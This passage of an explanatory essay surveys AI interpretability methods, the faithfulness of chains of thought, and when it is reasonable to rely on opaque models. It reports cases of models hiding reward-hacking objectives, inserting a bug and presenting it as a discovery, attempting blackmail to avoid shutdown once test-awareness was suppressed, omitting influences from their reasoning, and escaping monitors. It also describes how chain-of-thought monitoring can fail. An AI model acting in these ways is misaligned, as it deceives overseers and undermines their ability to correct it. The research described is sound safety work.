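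The team's March 2025 project tested whether the features were useful. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if the features captured real concepts, a classifier that used only a few of them should pick up fewer accidental patterns than an ordinary probe, and so handle new jailbreaks better. The classifier did worse than the probe, and the team gave this line of work lower priority, as it reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

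Other tests have been discouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that classifiers built on the features sometimes beat ordinary ones on a single data set, but that adding them to a pool of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data in which they knew every true feature, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. A low reconstruction error is little evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. In the (1, 0) example, features 2 and 5 rebuild the vector perfectly although neither is present.

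Detecting harmful requests is a slightly unfair test, though, because people can label such requests. Probes learn directly from labels, which gives them a big advantage here. The case for sparse autoencoders rests on concepts that nobody has labels for, and the DeepMind result is weaker evidence about those. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* seems consistent with this, since it allows that some future form of sparse autoencoder may prove useful even if current ones aren't.

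### Circuit tracing

A list of features still doesn't explain how a model gets from one to another. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing these steps, called circuit tracing, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained transcoders, networks that imitate a model's layers using sparse features. For a single prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output. They drew the result as a graph, removed the small contributions, and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

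In their best-known example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Another path ran from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. To check the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

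This was an advance because it showed an intermediate step that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. But the Anthropic team found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were mostly successes. Each graph covers only one prompt and describes the transcoders, which imitate the original model imperfectly. The graph shows the differences as unexplained errors.

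### Changing an activation to test a claim

Swapping Texas for California is a causal intervention. A researcher who thinks certain activations carry a concept predicts what the model would do if they carried a different one, then makes the change and compares the output with the prediction. She can remove a concept (ablation), copy activations from another input (patching), or add a vector that pushes the model towards a concept (steering). The probe left open whether h3 affects the answer in the expanded three-line network. Changing h3 shows that it doesn't, because the answer stays the same.

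OpenAI researchers tested sparse autoencoder features that seemed to be connected with misbehaviour, including ones associated with the words "fraudulent" and "hacker". They suppressed the features in a model that misbehaved and strengthened them in one that didn't. They found that many had a causal link to the behaviour, which is better evidence of a connection than the associated words alone.

McCoy and colleagues made much finer edits with a method they call DISCOVER. It addresses a weakness in the idea that a network only adds up the vectors for the concepts present, which would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same total. In 1990 Paul Smolensky, one of the co-authors, proposed that a network could multiply each word's vector by a vector for its role, such as subject or object, before adding.

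With small numbers, let cats be (1, 2), dogs (3, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1), and leave out the verb. Multiplying every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector produces a small grid, and adding the grids gives:

| Sentence | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

The subject is now in the left column and the object in the right, so the two sentences no longer look alike. DISCOVER learns word and role vectors that reproduce a real model's activations as closely as possible. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can subtract the part for one word in one role and add another part in its place.

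The team did this to GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with published weights. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model answers −14. When the team changed the 3 to an 8 in the model's activations but left the prompt unchanged, the model answered −34, the correct answer to the edited sum. They also moved the adjective in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model continued as if the economists had been the polite ones. Across 31 kinds of edit, in six tasks covering arithmetic, logic, code and language, the answer changed as predicted 90.3% of the time on average.

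An intervention can mislead if it is too narrow. When the team edited only the word's own vector, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well. Moving a word to a new role worked much less often, because GPT-OSS also spreads information about sentence structure over the vectors of other words. Someone who tried only the narrow edit might have concluded that sentence structure didn't matter.

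The 90.3% comes from one model working on short problems generated to a pattern. The team also had to supply the list of possible roles for each task, which would be hard to do for a task like "summarise this contract". They limited the main experiments to GPT-OSS because even those took more than 3,000 hours of processing on high-end chips. But the approach may extend further, since *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applies the same word-and-role formula to results from several interpretability methods and treats each method as a consistent but partial description of the same model.

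### The "global workspace" experiments

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) combined reading and editing to study Anthropic's Claude models. They asked whether a language model has anything that works like the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. According to that theory, specialised parts of the brain do most of their work unconsciously, and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once, so that a person can report it and reason with it. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

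Their tool, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation vector into a ranked list of words. To build it, they calculated how a slight change to the activations at one layer would change the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand ordinary prompts, which gives one table of numbers, J, for each layer. For an activation vector h, the lens is:

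```
word scores = softmax(Wu * norm(J*h))
```

Here Wu is the model's own table for converting final-layer vectors into a score for each word, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Words near the top of the list are those that such an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later. The averaging filters out words that the activation would make more likely only in a particular context.

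The lens often shows steps that the model never writes down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the spider vector for the ant vector, the answer became 6. Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, a swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

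The researchers then tested whether many parts of the model use the same vector. The same edit, which swapped France for China, changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But only 76 of 192 swaps among countries, months, animals and numbers worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the edit's strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was already weak in the lens, and swaps of number words had a low success rate. So the shared vector exists for some concepts, and for others the model either works differently or uses vectors that the lens doesn't capture.

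Their most revealing experiment on whether a model uses a representation, rather than merely containing it, involved passages in Spanish. When the researchers swapped Spanish for French in the activations, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens in both cases. A probe would have found it both times, but could not have shown that the model used that representation to identify the language and name an author, and not to continue the text.

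Removing the ten strongest lens vectors at each token also impaired some abilities more than others. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the heaviest version of the removal. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly.

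Gurnee and colleagues report several limits of the lens. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" (a malicious instruction hidden in material the model reads) shows up as two separate words. It lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate, which is the kind of structure DISCOVER is meant to find. It finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, and the researchers don't know whether the model or the lens is the reason. They also can't make sense of some of the lists. The lens vectors account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. That share doesn't measure importance, since this small component had most of the causal effect in the reasoning tests, but it does mean that the lens misses much of what happens in the model.

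Anthropic published outside responses alongside the paper, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In it, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark. They also list differences between these models and the brain, such as the loops of activity that sustain the contents of the brain's workspace and are largely absent from the models. In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the results on an open-weight model, which is reassuring because outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations.

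### What the tools have achieved in use

A fair way to test these tools is to hide a flaw in a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. Four teams investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and didn't find it. This is good evidence for giving auditors deep access, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

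Gurnee and colleagues later tried their lens on the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the flaw. In another model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared as it began responding to an ordinary request to write a credit card number checker. The results are striking, but the researchers already knew what each model had learned and which words to count.

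Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to spot. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that further training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, which simple tools can detect. A tendency that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such traces.

Checks on models awaiting release avoid this problem because nobody planted anything. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic used the lens to examine some of the model's test transcripts. In one, the model had failed to find a bug in some software, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it began adding the bug, before it had written any word related to deception. A careful reader of the full transcript would have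 caught this anyway, so the lens mostly added detail here.

Looking inside a model has also helped developers find and fix the cause of odd behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Anthropic used another tool, which translates activations into sentences, and its output suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers followed this up and found training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the original language.

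Interpretability can also show that a good test result means less than it seems to. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a staged situation where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, but it often remarked that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers removed vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", those remarks fell from 71% of runs to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still declined in the great majority, usually saying that blackmail is wrong. The edit might have disturbed the model in other ways too, so 13 in 180 isn't an estimate of how often it would attempt blackmail in a real office. But the original perfect score was evidently due in part to the model recognising the test.

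Interpretability also has uses outside safety work. In October 2025 Goodfire, the startup behind the neuron audit, reported that the Japanese company Rakuten was using Goodfire's probes to detect personal information in text. In January 2026 Goodfire's researchers announced that they had used interpretability to identify a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs, for Alzheimer's disease. Scientific uses like this have an advantage over safety checks. Doctors can test a candidate biomarker on new patients, and it can prove correct even if nobody understands the rest of the network.

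### Finding one mechanism and ruling out others

Safety checks often have to establish that something is absent. A developer may want to know that a model can't recognise a test and behave better during it, or that it has no hidden response to a trigger phrase. Finding a harmless mechanism doesn't rule out a harmful one, because a network can have more than one route to the same answer. The model in the Dallas example had two, one through Texas and one that skipped it.

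For a similar reason, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some computations bypass the vectors their lens can read, and that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might too. If "fake" and "trick" don't appear in the lens, the model may have no deceptive plan, or it may have one the lens can't detect.

Researchers can test whether an explanation is complete, at least for a given set of inputs, by replacing everything with the explanation and checking whether the model still works. McCoy and colleagues came close to this by replacing all of the vectors GPT-OSS used to represent the changing part of each problem with vectors generated by their formula. Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any of the six tasks. Whatever the formula left out therefore can't have mattered much for those problems, which is a stronger claim than finding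 one mechanism among possibly many.

The claim applies only to those problems. A mechanism activated by a trigger phrase would have stayed inactive throughout, and a developer who doesn't know the phrase can't put it in the test set. Nobody has yet built a comparable replacement that covers everything people ask a frontier model to do. In their July review, *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) judge that explanation methods are still far from accounting for all of a model's behaviour.

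Developers can instead try to measure how often their tools miss flaws, by planting many different kinds and counting how many the auditors find. This would at least give an error rate for audits that find nothing. But if Minder and colleagues are right about the traces that narrow training leaves, the tools would probably miss flaws that nobody planted more often.

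## Can a model's own account of its reasoning be believed?

Most frontier models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers call this text the chain of thought. It is mostly in ordinary language, so anyone can read it without special tools. It would get around much of the black box problem if it were faithful, meaning that it stated what actually caused the output and not just a plausible explanation.

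### Text as working memory

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to expect a model's written reasoning to affect its answers on hard problems. The reason lies in the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can return to an earlier one only through the text. Each word the model writes enters at the first layer, along with everything else the model reads.

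Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can do one step, and a problem needs 300 steps that each depend on the one before. The model can't finish in one pass, so it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back at least twice. Real layers don't correspond to steps this neatly, but the number of dependent steps a model can do in one pass is still limited. This limit fits the "global workspace" experiments, in which damage to a model's internal reasoning hurt its maths much less when it could write out its working.

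Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity to do so. On an easy question, the model may write out its reasoning from habit even though its answer was already settled. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) makes a similar distinction in medicine, between diagnosing a mysterious illness and recognizing an obvious abnormality on an X-ray.

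Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, only some of the information it uses must be in the text. Other relevant reasoning can stay in the activations. The model's design also doesn't guarantee that the words have their usual meanings, though Korbak and colleagues think they generally do in current models, because the models learned to write from human text.

Researchers can check whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes out. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this in 16 models, on tasks that included school maths problems and judging whether a text is positive or negative. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. On maths, the figure was 54% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained specifically to reason. The paper calls unnecessary steps "decorative".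 That seems harsh, because a strong model may not need any working for tasks this easy, and two steps that repeat each other will both look unnecessary. Still, o4-mini's working on a maths problem is better evidence of how it reached its answer than the other models' working is.

### How a model said it added 36 and 59

The clearest example of a false account comes from the circuit-tracing project that produced the Dallas graph. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One roughly estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one that ends in 5, so the rough estimate and the last digit together give 95.

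When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as taught in school. That method gives the right answer, so a reader would have no reason to doubt the explanation. The model probably learned to add and to explain addition separately, picking up the explanation from people's descriptions of how they add. Nothing in training required that explanation to match the model's own method. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) lists misdescribed calculations among the known failures of models' self-reports.

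When a model explains its answer after giving it, the explanation can't have influenced the answer. Reasoning written beforehand should be more trustworthy because it at least could have.

### Hints in multiple-choice questions

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint pointing to a particular option. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably influenced it, and they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

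Both models date from early 2025. Young's own study, from March 2026, ran the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. The study doesn't cover the closed frontier models of 2026, so the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shouldn't be quoted as if it described current versions of Claude.

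The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Share that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

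Models mentioned hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that involved social pressure. Young also cites an earlier test of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. Perhaps models mainly mention what looks odd or improper. If so, their accounts would help people catch blatant misconduct but would be less useful for noticing ordinary bias, such as deference to an expert.

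The lowest figure in the table may be partly an artefact. The sixth hint only moved the target option to first place, yet it changed 186 answers. Some of those changes were probably accidents, since almost any alteration to a prompt can change the answer of a model that is close to undecided. If about 186 of the earlier-conversation hint's 650 cases were accidents, the model would have had no influence to report in more than a quarter of them.

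The results also depend on the grading method. A different procedure raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the original experiment and 74.8% in Young's, a gap Young attributes to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show whether models have become more honest about hints. In both studies, though, models often left out a hint that had changed their answer.

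Users learn even less when a company shows them only the final answer. Using a cruder keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognised. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, which doesn't invite a discussion of influences.

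### "Reasoning Theater"

A model can also mislead a reader about when it reached its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Goodfire, used three methods to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from many points in their reasoning. The first used a probe to read the model's activations, the second cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, and the third had another language model judge whether the text so far had settled on an option. If the first two methods succeed well before the third, the model has reached its answer before its text shows it.

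They used MMLU-Redux, an easier set of questions that mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On the easier set, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the text reader caught up only later. For 215 of 522 easy questions, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout the reasoning. On one of these, about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change.

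On the hard questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between how fast the probe and the text reader improved. A gap near zero means the text keeps pace with the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, the difference was smaller, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227. These results are roughly what the working-memory argument predicts, because the text tracks the computation best on questions where the model needs to write out its reasoning.

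A probe can find information that the model never uses, as with the idle unit h3 in the expanded three-line network. The forced answers address most of this concern because the model itself gives the answer early. The researchers also tried ending the reasoning as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence. On the easy questions, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its accuracy and produced 68% less text.

"Theater" is a loaded word for this, though. A student who thinks of the right answer at once and then checks the other options isn't pretending. Some of the text was also apparently meaningful. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking appeared about twice as often per step when the probe was less confident, although the researchers couldn't reliably match them to the moments when its prediction changed. The narrower, practical problem is that someone who reads "let me recall the term"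 will think the answer is still open, when in these cases it was almost certainly already settled.

### Asking a model what it notices

These experiments compare what a model writes with what caused its answer. A more direct test inserts something into the model's activations and checks whether the model can detect it. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) calls this "targeted digital neurosurgery" and credits Jack Lindsey of Anthropic with devising it in 2025.

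Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked about one word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a vector for that concept. He told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", added the vector to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before it mentioned the word, and then name the concept correctly. If it mentioned the word first, it might have inferred the injection from its own output.

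Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to notice anything. Injecting the same vectors didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

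In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But when he also injected a vector representing "bread" into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text, which is some evidence of introspection. The result also means that someone who can edit a model's activations can make it report an intention it never had.

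Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model named the correct concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then fill in a likely word.

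The control questions are a reason for caution. At one of the settings that worked well, Qwen also reported in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The rates for the real question were higher, so an effect remains, but an injection evidently makes the model more likely to agree with odd claims.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports the distinction between noticing an injection and naming what was injected. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the two rely on largely separate mechanisms in different layers. The paper also traces the ability to detect injections to the later stages of training. Before those stages, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

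Later training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the activations associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. If so, a model's report that it notices nothing may be a trained habit. Wording also affects accuracy. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document about introspection cut one Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% but raised a Qwen model's.

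These results don't settle whether models have experiences, and Lindsey doesn't claim otherwise. They are rather discouraging for someone who wants to know why a model refused a loan or chose a diagnosis. Models have some access to their own activations, but noticing an injected word one time in five falls far short of reliably explaining a decision.

### The case for keeping reasoning readable

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, 41 authors from the main AI companies, universities and research institutes, argued for protecting chains of thought even though they knew these were often unfaithful. They proposed having an automated monitor read the text and flag signs of misbehaviour. This can work even when the text is incomplete. For example, models about to exploit a flaw in a test have written things like "Let's hack". A harmful plan that needs long reasoning would also have to appear in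 the text at some point, at least in current designs.

The hint experiments only slightly weaken this argument, because a model can follow a hint without any reasoning. They measure whether a model tends to write out its reasoning, whereas the strongest case for monitoring is that hard tasks require it to. But the argument doesn't cover harmful acts that take little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues concede that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety for such acts, and that the range of these acts will grow as models do more reasoning within their activations.

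Korbak and colleagues ask developers to test how well people and monitors can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers one such test, which scores whether a reader can follow the text and whether it covers the reasoning behind the answer. Korbak and colleagues don't ask developers to promise unconditionally to keep chains of thought as they are, since some ways of shaping a model's reasoning might make it safer.

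They called the opportunity "fragile" in their title. They warned that training can make written reasoning less informative, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) later found the same. New designs could also make it less informative by letting a model take more steps before it has to write anything. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reportedly used such a design, a looped transformer, in GPT-6 Astra. Looping sends activations through the same layers several times, so the 100 layers in the earlier example could do 300 steps with nothing written in between. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that others might go further even if OpenAI did not.

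Pachocki was one of the 41 authors, as Gizmodo pointed out when Astra appeared. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The fuller document published with the model, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, called the decrease "substantial". OpenAI found that models of this class could escape its monitors under adversarial conditions. It stressed that the evidence came mostly from tests in which the model was told to try to escape them, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

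That second reassurance is hard to assess. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but OpenAI's internal monitoring covers chains of thought as well as actions. If the simulation's flags also relied on chains of thought, less informative ones would lower the count too. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

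## When is it reasonable to rely on a system nobody can fully inspect?

Every day, people rely on things they can't inspect. A passenger boards a plane without examining its engines, and a patient swallows a tablet without knowing what it does to his cells. Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will work. Trust, in the ordinary sense, involves more. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that failed reliance brings disappointment, while failed trust brings betrayal. A broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but can't betray him as a friend could.

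In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) draws on Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's research into how people use words related to trust. Malle and Ullman found four main ideas, which they grouped into performance trust (reliable and capable) and moral trust (sincere and ethical). Wood describes a weapon that finds and hits enemy vehicles very dependably but takes no account of nearby civilians. A second weapon that holds back near civilians would strike less dependably but behave more ethically. Wood concludes that it makes little sense to rank the two on a single scale of trustworthiness.

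Relying on an AI system is reasonable when the evidence makes success likely enough for what is at stake. People can apply this standard to a system that reads X-rays without first deciding whether AI can be sincere. Confidence is only how sure a person feels, and a driver can feel quite sure of brakes that no mechanic has checked in ten years.

### A good record in place of an explanation

In 2019 the bioethicist Alex John London argued that doctors already rely on black boxes, and are right to. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still can't fully explain why lithium steadies people with bipolar disorder. Evidence that patients got better justified the prescriptions. London added that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so doctors who insist on an explanation may make worse choices than those who go by measured accuracy.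 For instance, doctors in the 1980s gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, on the sensible theory that these led to sudden death. A large trial then found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave this idea a general form in *Grounds for trust* (2018). They started from process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Their version for computer simulations, computational reliabilism, uses four sources of evidence that don't require anyone to follow every step of the calculation. Researchers can check that the program calculates correctly and matches measurements, test whether the results hold when the assumptions change slightly, look at the record of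 earlier successes and failures, and draw on experts' knowledge.

Reliabilism can be stricter than a demand for transparency. Durán extends the view to algorithms generally in *Beyond transparency* (2025) and discusses one that classifies people as criminals or non-criminals. Someone who looks for transparency may follow how the algorithm reached its verdict on a suspect and accept it as justified. A reliabilist asks what research, testing and expertise support the algorithm, and rejects the verdict if these don't make the algorithm reliable.

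The comparison with medicine has a weakness, though. Aspirin affects different patients differently, but it can't detect whether it is being taken in a clinical trial or at home and change its effects accordingly. A language model's output depends on everything in its input, including signs of what sort of situation it is in. In August 2026 OpenAI reported preliminary experiments on how often its models broke into computer systems outside their assigned task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the company added the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products.

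Lithium has also stayed the same substance for as long as doctors have prescribed it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before reviewers have finished with the current version. Part of the model's track record then comes from earlier versions.

Reliabilists also face an old difficulty called the generality problem. An answer about a child's medication could count as one of the model's answers, one of its medical answers, or one of its answers about children's doses. The model may have a different success rate on each, and reliabilism has no rule for which rate justifies believing the answer. The choice is fairly easy for a system that reads one kind of scan and never changes, and London's argument works well there. His argument is much weaker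 for a general model that people use for purposes no tester listed.

### People are opaque too

Nick Chater and Simon Myers, in an article for Warwick Business School, observe that people manage with another black box, the human brain. A brain has around 100 billion neurons and something like 100 trillion connections, and nobody inspects a colleague's before working with her. Her explanations don't reveal its workings either, since people often make up plausible reasons afterwards without realising. Others therefore test what she says by asking what would change her mind and comparing today's answer with yesterday's. Chater and Myers suggest testing AI systems this way throughout their use, not only before release. They also warn that a system could pass every such check and still be deceiving its users.

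People can't be fully inspected either, but trust between them rests partly on a shared nature that AI lacks. People have similar brains, bodies and experiences, so a person can make a fair guess about how a colleague will act in a situation new to both of them. Such guesses are less safe with a language model, which can give a human-sounding explanation that doesn't match its method. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the 1 when it had added the numbers in a quite different way.

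Accountability also makes it more reasonable to rely on someone whose thinking we can't fully inspect. A surgeon knows she can lose her licence and reputation if she is careless, whereas a model has nothing comparable to lose. Wood and Rebera argue that only humans can bear moral responsibility, and that this is one reason to keep them prominent wherever opaque systems are used. A developer can pay damages, which gives it a reason to be careful, but even a careful developer can't say what most of the network does.

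People also have thousands of years of experience with human error and dishonesty. Examinations, second signatures and surprise inspections came out of that experience. Experience with frontier models covers a few years, and much of it is with models that developers have since replaced.

Soldiers and police officers rely on dogs in dangerous work, although a dog can't explain itself or take responsibility. Wood proposes that people who use opaque AI in medicine or war should at first think of themselves as handlers, who learn a particular system's habits and answer for what it does. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility. However, a handler may spend years with one animal, and that animal's bad habits don't spread to others. A fault in a model's weights is in every copy, so if a thousand hospitals use the model, the fault could reach all of them on the same day and harm many more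 patients than one careless doctor could.

### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

With that many uses, even very rare failures matter, and testing is poor at ruling those out. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time, independently of the other times. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

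```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n * ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), which is about -3
p = 3/n, approximately
```

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If people use the system a million times a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 1,000 failures a day.

The bound isn't an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower. But a clean record often can't tell a good system from a much better one:

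| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 3,000 tests | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | 333 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |

The developer would need three million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day. Whether that much testing is worthwhile depends on the use, since people can tolerate a thousand clumsy emails in a million drafts a day but not a thousand wrong insulin doses.

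Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the tests are independent, testers notice every failure, and the system stays the same after testing. If 3,000 prompts were made by rewording 30 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, which would allow a failure rate of nearly 10%. If testers miss half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Above all, the tests have to resemble real use. Suppose a system handles a million requests a day and has passed all 3,000 of its tests. If the tests were a random sample of real requests, we could be about 95% confident that it fails at most 1,000 times a day. But if 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the tests, and the system fails on half of those, it will fail 5,000 times a day. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, in which case more tests of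 the same kind don't help.

Developers can reduce the mismatch between test requests and real ones by first releasing a system to a few users and closely checking a random sample of what it does for them. The bound on the failure rate then applies to real requests, at least from those users. This method suits failures mild enough to let happen and count, but not catastrophic ones.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

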